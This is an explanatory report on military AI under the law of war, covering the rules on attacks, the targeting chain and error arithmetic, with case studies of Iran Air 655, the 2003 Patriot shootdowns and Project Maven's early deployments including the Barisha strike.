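# Military AI and the law of war: what deployments show about lawful and predictable behaviour

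## What the law asks of an attack, and what end-to-end compliance means

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, find targets, steer weapons and estimate the damage afterwards. It includes decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend information for a person who decides, for example by producing a list of proposed targets. It also includes autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries around the world already use AI in surveillance, targeting and logistics, as Assaad and Dorsey describe in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025). They argue that reports from the war in Gaza cast doubt on supporters' expectation that AI will make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians.

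Whether a particular use of military AI is lawful depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. The legal researcher Geairon argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that the rules on attacks stay the same when software is used, but the picture of the facts to which people apply them changes. An officer who approves a strike owes the same duties whether a computer or a scout with binoculars identified the target.

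### The rules on attacks

The main written source of the law on attacks is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

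Under Article 52, a building, vehicle or other object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The last phrase matters for any system that works from a database, because a barracks that has become a clinic fails the test even if the records still list it as a barracks. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 sets the same rule for homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians.

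Article 51's proportionality rule bans an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". The same article bans indiscriminate attacks, which include firing without aiming at a specific military objective and using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

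Article 57, on precautions in attack, sets out what people must do to comply with these bans. It requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm is excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. Civilians must get a warning unless circumstances rule it out.

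"Attack" covers defensive as well as offensive violence, so a battery that shoots down an approaching aircraft is attacking it. But the Protocol's detailed rules apply to fighting at sea and in the air mainly when it puts civilians on land at risk. In other cases, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", and the older law of naval and air warfare governs the rest.

The Protocol binds only its parties, which numbered 175 states as of June 2025 according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. These three states must look to customary law, the rules that bind states generally because states follow them and accept them as law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of custom, conclude that the duties to take constant care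 and feasible precautions are customary. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the United States generally accepts the Protocol's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom. Iran also relies on customary humanitarian law, and its Foreign Ministry accused Israel of flagrantly violating it in a 2025 statement. These core rules bind Israel too, even though it is not a party to the treaty. The ICRC casebook describes the law on attacks as very similar whether the enemy is a state or an armed group.

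The rule on doubt has been more contested. In 2015 the US Department of Defense wrote in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this in 2023, and under the manual commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Michael Schmitt traces the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He adds that the United States had long accepted the presumption for objects and still has reservations about some interpretations of the rule for persons.

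### Error and violation

Commanders rarely have all the facts, so their decisions are judged in law on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what an investigator finds later. The revised US manual refers to good-faith judgement based on information available at the time. In its 2003 Galić judgment, which Schmitt quotes, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's information and circumstances, that the person is a combatant.

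The word "reasonably" matters here because without it a force could avoid blame by not looking for information. According to a post published by the ICRC (2019), the rules on precautions require forces to gather information well before an attack. According to another post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, the attacker must consider all relevant information reasonably available.

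Armed forces have used various formulas for how certain an attacker must be about a target, among them "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", but Schmitt thinks a single threshold is too simple. He argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises, and less as the danger to civilians from a mistake rises. This is one scholar's model, but the US manual lists similar considerations, including the time and resources available and the risk to friendly forces. If the model is roughly right, no level of accuracy can make a targeting tool lawful in general. A one-in-ten chance of error might be tolerable when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, but not when it is a parked lorry that someone could watch for another day.

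A mistaken strike can therefore be lawful. Suppose a patrol watches a house for two days, sees armed men carry rockets inside, looks for civilians by every means it has and calls in a strike. An hour earlier, the men had left through a tunnel and a family had taken shelter in the house. The strike kills the family, but under the reasonableness standard the patrol has broken no rule.

An attack can also be unlawful even if it harms no civilians. A crew that fires at a building nobody has checked breaches the duty to verify, even if only enemy soldiers turn out to be inside. A commander who expects to kill forty shoppers at a market to destroy one truck violates proportionality, even if the market turns out to be closed that day.

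Lawyers describe the first case differently. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats distinction as an objective obligation, so a strike on something that is in fact civilian is a violation on its face. It presents the allowance for reasonable good-faith belief as a qualifier that the United States adds. Schmitt's authorities, which include the Galić judgment and an expert manual on air warfare, suggest that the allowance has wider support. Both agree that the attacker must have acted reasonably, and Just Security treats a failure to verify as a breach in its own right.

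Criminal guilt requires more than an unlawful attack. Boothby writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directed the attack at them with the required knowledge. Hathaway and Khan, however, point to international courts that have accepted recklessness as sufficient in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024).

Hathaway and Khan also identify several kinds of targeting failure in more than 1,300 confidential US military assessments of reported civilian casualties: misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, people who entered the area after the weapon was on its way, and bad estimates of harm before the strike. If someone walks into the blast area while the bomb is falling, the strike counts as an error but is seldom evidence of a violation. A misidentified target may or may not be evidence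 of one, depending on what the crew could have checked.

The share of results that turn out wrong (the error rate) does not show the share of attacks in which someone broke a legal duty (the violation rate). Suppose two armies each strike 1,000 targets and hit 50 wrong ones, so both have an error rate of 5%. The first used every feasible source to verify each target and may have committed no violation, while the second verified nothing and may have breached the duty to verify 1,000 times.

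Error rates still have legal weight, because a commander who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten has a reason to doubt every name it produces. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that, once a force builds such a tool into its targeting, the duty to verify includes precautions to ensure that the tool is accurate and reliable.

### The targeting chain

An attack is part of a long sequence of work, which American doctrine divides into six phases. Just Security lists them as the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The sequence from collecting data to assessing the result is called the targeting chain. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through a similar chain that uses software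 at many steps. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes the technology as already in use, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

An army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town for changes and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Such software can mistake ordinary change for a threat, and nobody yet has any particular reason to rule that out here.

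Next, the army draws an electronic boundary around the centre and logs every phone that crosses it. One phone sends a text message, which a language model translates. The words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

At the identification stage, the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten. It classes everyone at seven or above as a member. The evidence is social media posts, calls and online contacts, and camera sightings near a base. The analyst has three minutes to review it, skips part of it and confirms the score.

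Selection follows quickly. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels the objects going into the trucks as large boxes or crates and the people carrying them as military-aged males. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The remaining stages are the strike and the assessment, when the army has to work out whom and what it hit.

A decision-support system can be used at every one of these stages except the release of the weapon, though formally it only makes proposals. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating this as reassuring, because the reported systems now identify, select and nominate targets, and much of the legal judgement lies in those steps. Christo's analyst could still reject a proposal, but had three minutes to do so. A score of seven also leaves out information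 that *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* says is necessary for a reasonable decision: how good the sources are, what remains uncertain and what else might explain the evidence.

An autonomous weapon enters the targeting process later and takes over more of it. People choose a type of target, an area and a length of time, and launch the weapon. It then identifies and selects targets itself, so those stages happen a second time, after the last human decision. Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, so before launch they must satisfy themselves that whatever the weapon will accept as a target, in that place and during those hours, will be a military objective. They cannot confirm that a particular truck is military, because they do not yet know which truck the weapon will select. The duty to call off an attack that has gone wrong also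 becomes hard to meet unless someone can watch the weapon and stop it.

End-to-end compliance means that the whole chain, including people and records, complies with the law. One lawful or accurate component is not enough. The translation of Christo's message might be perfect and the strike still unlawful because nobody asked who else was in the building. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a system could pass a weapons review, the legal examination that a state carries out before using a new weapon, and then contribute to violations through the speed and scale of its use. Records are included because, as Geairon argues, unless someone can trace how people read and weighed the information, it becomes difficult to establish afterwards whether they met the requirements of proportionality and precaution.

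### Where the fog comes from

Schmitt and Schauss doubt that sensors will eliminate the uncertainty of battle, which soldiers call the fog of war, because every improvement in sensing encourages new ways to hide, often cheap ones. When judging a targeting system, it helps to separate this uncertainty by source, because different sources need different remedies.

Geairon notes that databases frequently omit information such as the informal routes aid workers use in wartime. A model that estimates civilian harm from such data will not reveal these gaps, so people need to observe the area directly.

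Some targeting information was once true but is now out of date. Just Security cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for which the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. Only a new observation can correct this kind of error, however much the old record is analysed.

The law of war permits some deception. Article 37 of the Protocol lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation among the permitted ruses, but forbids combatants to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians. So an army that uses image-recognition software must expect even a law-abiding enemy to try to fool the software. The usual defence is a second source of information that the enemy would have to falsify separately.

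The last source is ambiguity, where the information is available, current and free of deception but still has more than one plausible explanation. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. A sharper image of the digging would not resolve the ambiguity, but waiting might, if the attacker has time.

### Predictable behaviour and the arithmetic of a chain

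A predictable weapon can still carry out unlawful attacks, which is easy to overlook when engineers and commanders ask for predictable systems. A weapon that fires at every vehicle entering a certain road is entirely predictable, but it will attack an ambulance that turns into the road. An attack can also be lawful when nobody can predict which target the weapon will hit. If a weapon is released over a stretch of open sea where only enemy warships are present, any ship it hits is a military objective. Uncertainty about which target will be hit is tolerable only if someone has made sure that every possible target is lawful, and the law still bans weapons whose effects nobody can confine.

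Predictions about a whole chain are harder than predictions about its parts. Take five steps, each of which gives the right result for 99% of targets, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that a fault at one step makes a fault at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

Out of 1,000 targets, then, about 951 pass through every step without a fault and about 49 have at least one. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.774, and about 226 targets have a fault. These are counts of faulty results, not violations. Not all of them are false positives, meaning people or objects wrongly marked as lawful targets, because some faults would make the army miss a real target.

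In practice, the steps are not independent, because they draw on the same databases, often run on related software, and meet the same smoke, jamming or unfamiliar dialect at the same moment. This need not increase the number of targets affected by an error. That number would range from 10 in 1,000, if all five steps failed on the same targets, to 50, if their failures never coincided. The figure of 49, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, provided that each step is right 99% of the time. But the 99% would normally come from tests, and Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield. Bad conditions can reduce the accuracy of all five steps at once.

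Relying on the same evidence weakens the checks more. A human reviewer who catches nine faults in ten, working from separate evidence, would reduce the 49 faulty results to about five. If the reviewer opens the same outdated record that misled the software, the record will appear to confirm the target, and all 49 faulty results will remain despite the extra approval.

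## Automated air defence: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Armed forces automated air defence early because an incoming missile may leave a crew only a minute or two to respond. The US Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, and the US Army's Patriot does a similar job on land. An Aegis ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Official inquiries into these incidents published at least some of their findings.

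Unlike much of today's military AI, neither system learned from data. Engineers wrote the rules by which the computers tracked and classified aircraft, and could in principle trace any result back to the code. Even so, such systems were often hard to predict. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) describes a Patriot battery in the 1991 Gulf War whose timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Ding argues that military AI will inherit such problems because it too is software that contractors write and soldiers use in ways the contractors did not foresee.

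### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the case from the data tapes of the cruiser USS Vincennes and its crew's testimony. At 10:13 Iranian time on 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. As the plane crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

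In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers an electronic query with a code. Flight 655 sent a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. At about 10:20, the ship's identification supervisor also saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft send and American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to the crew.

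The code probably came from somewhere other than the airliner. The supervisor's equipment picked up replies from one patch of sky, which did not move with the aircraft selected on the screen. For almost 90 seconds it stayed over Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day let signals travel unusually far.

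At 10:21, the crew of the Vincennes told the regional commander that they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. When the plane came within 20 miles, Rogers held fire because the crew had detected no fighter radar. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and hard turns at 30 knots were throwing books and equipment across the control room.

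The reports that reached Rogers were accurate on range and altitude until the plane was about 15 miles away. A petty officer then began calling out that it was descending. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first of these calls, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard.

The tapes and the crew's accounts differed on nearly everything that had made the plane look hostile:

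| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Mode III throughout | Mode II, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing continuously to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and turning to attack |

The figure of 7,800 feet was real, but it came too late to explain the decision to fire. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of it to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The ship's report that day included the same figure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that the plane had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

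### Why the crew misread a working system

Aegis did not identify the plane as a fighter. Crowe wrote that its makers had never advertised it as able to recognise aircraft types, and left that judgement to people. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller displays at individual consoles, so checking whether the plane was climbing meant comparing readings taken at different moments.

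Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which stress led him to distort new data to fit his belief that the plane was an F-14. He had some reason to expect a military plane, since American ships in the area had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners in the previous month. Ding reports that later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. These explanations can both be true, but they call for different remedies. A clearer display helps a crew that has trouble finding the plane's altitude, but it may do little if the crew is no longer checking.

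Ding also found that the display problem had been raised in the mid-1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the contractor that built Aegis, argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe's managers worried about screen space and radar precision, and said the Navy had not asked for one. Testing had not exposed the weakness. Government auditors reported in 1988 that crews on the test ranges could work out roughly when a threat would come and from where.

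The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computer's data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and added that without the F-14 label the plane would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, better displays might not have saved the airliner, because it would still have been assumed hostile. That assumption is also hard to reconcile with the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

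### Blame, law and the settlement with Iran

Fogarty judged the crew against American rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire, and found nobody negligent. The test under humanitarian law is whether the crew took all reasonable precautions before attacking what was in fact a civilian aircraft. Crist's view of the facts suggests they did not, because the officer advising Rogers on air threats had the altitude on a display directly in front of him and passed on the false report without looking. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, and that Rogers had learned of the threat less than five minutes before he had to decide.

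Two sailors on another American ship, USS Sides, recalled identifying the same aircraft as a civilian flight, though the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. The ship's captain judged the plane no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. A crew could therefore assess the aircraft correctly in the time available, at least if it was not in a gunfight.

The warnings were a weak precaution. The Vincennes called repeatedly on civilian and military distress frequencies but did not make clear which aircraft it was addressing. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, was probably not listening. He recommended that ships include an aircraft's transponder code in their warnings.

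He also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to look for a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft, and to train crews against drones flying like airliners. Crowe suggested studying an indicator that would show "ascending" or "descending", much like the one Jaffe had wanted. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the recommendations as amended and sent them to the Navy for action. He also ordered the withdrawal of the only sanction, a letter of censure that Crist had given the air-warfare officer.

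Fogarty and Crowe held Iran partly or mainly responsible, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran's position is that the United States recklessly shot down the plane, in violation of international law, after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. The ship's location is also in dispute, as its warnings placed it in international waters, while Ding places it in Iran's. The two governments settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

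### The Tornado and the one-minute decision

Friendly fire is not in itself a breach of IHL. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence against the adversary, and the rule of distinction protects civilians, not a force's own combat aircraft. The Patriot shootdowns are therefore evidence about predictability and control, though a computer that misclassifies a jet as a missile could do the same with an airliner.

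Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and would have threatened the battery itself.

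The computer classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but none came. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that theirs had failed. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters by radio through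 a neighbouring unit and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around it.

The soldiers had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British board agreed that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement, but held that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. Repairing the transponder would not have changed the broad criteria, so another aircraft that failed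 to reply could still have been misidentified.

### Automatic mode and the F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how it happened. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped the Army respond to the shootdowns.

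Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works in much more crowded air, and under early guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after 1991, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that moved too fast for manual control.

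After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the system to fire. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to White's jet.

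Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A published summary also said that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In Hawley's account, the operators were responding to a missile that did not exist, and he doubts they knew they had engaged a jet. His version explains more, but it is one expert's reconstruction. In both accounts a person had to act before launch, and in Hawley's that person did not know what the action would do.

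### What the Patriot inquiries changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, roughly 4,000 for each enemy missile, and the board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

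At that ratio, even very rare errors matter. If Patriot made three million such observations and wrongly classified one in a million as a missile, it would raise three false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a quarter of its alarms would be false. The actual share was similar. Hawley counts the two shootdowns as two of only 11 engagements, or 18%. Measured against 41,000 sorties, they come to about one in 20,000, and a test that reported only that figure would make the system look very safe.

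The board identified three shortfalls: the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The IFF problem had already appeared in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing the IFF, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check with controllers after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in May 2004 that the board's recommendations were being implemented.

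The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed the danger to friendly jets but also much of the protection Patriot provided, because a ballistic missile could arrive before permission did. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and the arrangement went untested because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained in force.

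The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

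## Project Maven's first deployments in Iraq, Syria and Somalia

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in April 2017, gave American forces software that learned from examples, unlike Aegis and Patriot, which followed rules written by engineers. Its first task was to find objects in drone video, because the United States was filming far more than its analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a great deal.

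Much of what the public knows about early Maven comes from Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, based on hundreds of interviews. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) writes that reporters have been unable to use freedom-of-information requests on the programme for years and that its budget is classified. Kraus finds the book neutral but notes that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

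### From drone footage to boxes on a screen

Maven used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. Developers train such software on labelled pictures until it can pick out similar objects in new ones. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven's developers first used thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In the field, the software went through live video frame by frame and marked possible people and vehicles on the analyst's screen. A mark meant only that something looked like a person or vehicle, and humans still had to judge whether a marked person was a fighter.

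Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted Project Maven's software in the field by the end of 2017. That December it reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which US special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because someone on the team knew a commander. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. The law of war requires attackers to take the same precautions to protect civilians in Somalia as anywhere else.

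The first version treated each frame as a separate picture, so it might find a truck in one frame and lose it in the next, which made the marks flicker on and off. It also marked far too many things. The special operators disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet".

Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to adjust the software alongside the operators. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The turning point came during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Still, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, Kraus reports. By the end of 2018 Maven had reached over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though Manson says it was "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

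### What the accuracy figures measure

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. No newer public figures appear to have replaced these, but image recognition has improved quickly, so they are a poor guide to the models in use now.

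This kind of score measures how often the software or the analyst labels an object correctly. It may not count false alarms. If a street contains 100 vehicles and the software labels 60 of them correctly, it could score 60% even if it also mistakes 500 rubbish heaps for vehicles. Kraus's figure for the early software is the share of the software's marks that were wrong, so the two cannot be compared directly.

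Test results also depend on whether testers count frames or objects. Suppose software finds a parked truck in 60% of frames. In video running at 30 frames a second, the box marking the truck would be missing from about 12 frames every second, which would irritate anyone watching. But a tester who checked only whether the software found the truck at some point would record a success.

Software can help analysts even if it is less accurate than they are, because it may catch objects they miss. If analysts miss 16 objects in 100, the software misses 40, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about six (0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064). The person in the bushes was presumably an object that the software caught and analysts would have missed. But analysts also have to spend time dismissing false marks, and in Somalia they at first decided that the software's help was not worth that time.

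The software performs worse in conditions unlike its training footage. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, reports that Manson puts the first Maven models below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models were not ready for snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered more satellite images and had them retrained overnight.

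Users also cannot rely on such software's confidence ratings to show when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a different, experimental US Air Force targeting tool that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90%. He blamed the training data.

None of these percentages measures how often targeting was lawful. Software can correctly label a pickup truck without showing whether it carries fighters or farm workers, and identifying the object is only the first step an attacker must take in deciding whether a strike is lawful.

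### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Three men were driving through the village in a van when American helicopter fire killed two of them, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers going home from an olive press and did not know about the raid.

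Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation, reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi takes this vehicle to be Barakat's van. That is plausible, but General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, called the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent", so Maven could have detected a different one.

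The fullest official account is a Pentagon assessment from June 2020. NPR sued for it and described a redacted copy in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it drive 165 metres and did not try to stop it. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The men got out and ran, and the Americans fired at them again.

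US Central Command rejected the claim that the men were civilians. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that the van had accelerated towards the helicopter after the warning shots, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. Central Command treated both as signs of hostile intent and described the force as "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled".

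The evidence for this was thin. The military found no weapons. An official initially said that people in the van had fired at the helicopters, but according to an internal email from 2020, no shots came from it. A pilot had taken a second explosion as proof that the van carried weapons, but the assessment could not establish what the explosion was. The analyst who summarised the case recommended adding a top-secret annex on why the men counted as combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command later found no record of one. Its investigators did not interview Barakat.

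After NPR's reporting, Central Command opened a second review. By August 2024 the review was "nearing the end" and would lead to a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, had given the Pentagon receipts showing that he carried olives to a press in the days before the strike. The military never released the review's results, Shabibi reported in November 2026.

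If the software did find Barakat's van, it correctly detected a vehicle. People then inferred from the van's movement that its occupants were hostile, and that judgement is contested. Better detection would not have improved the inference. It might have given the troops more time to block the road or warn the driver, but they used little of the time they had. Detection could also have made matters worse by drawing attention to a van that would otherwise have driven past. The effect depends on when the software marked the vehicle and what the commander was told, neither of which is public.

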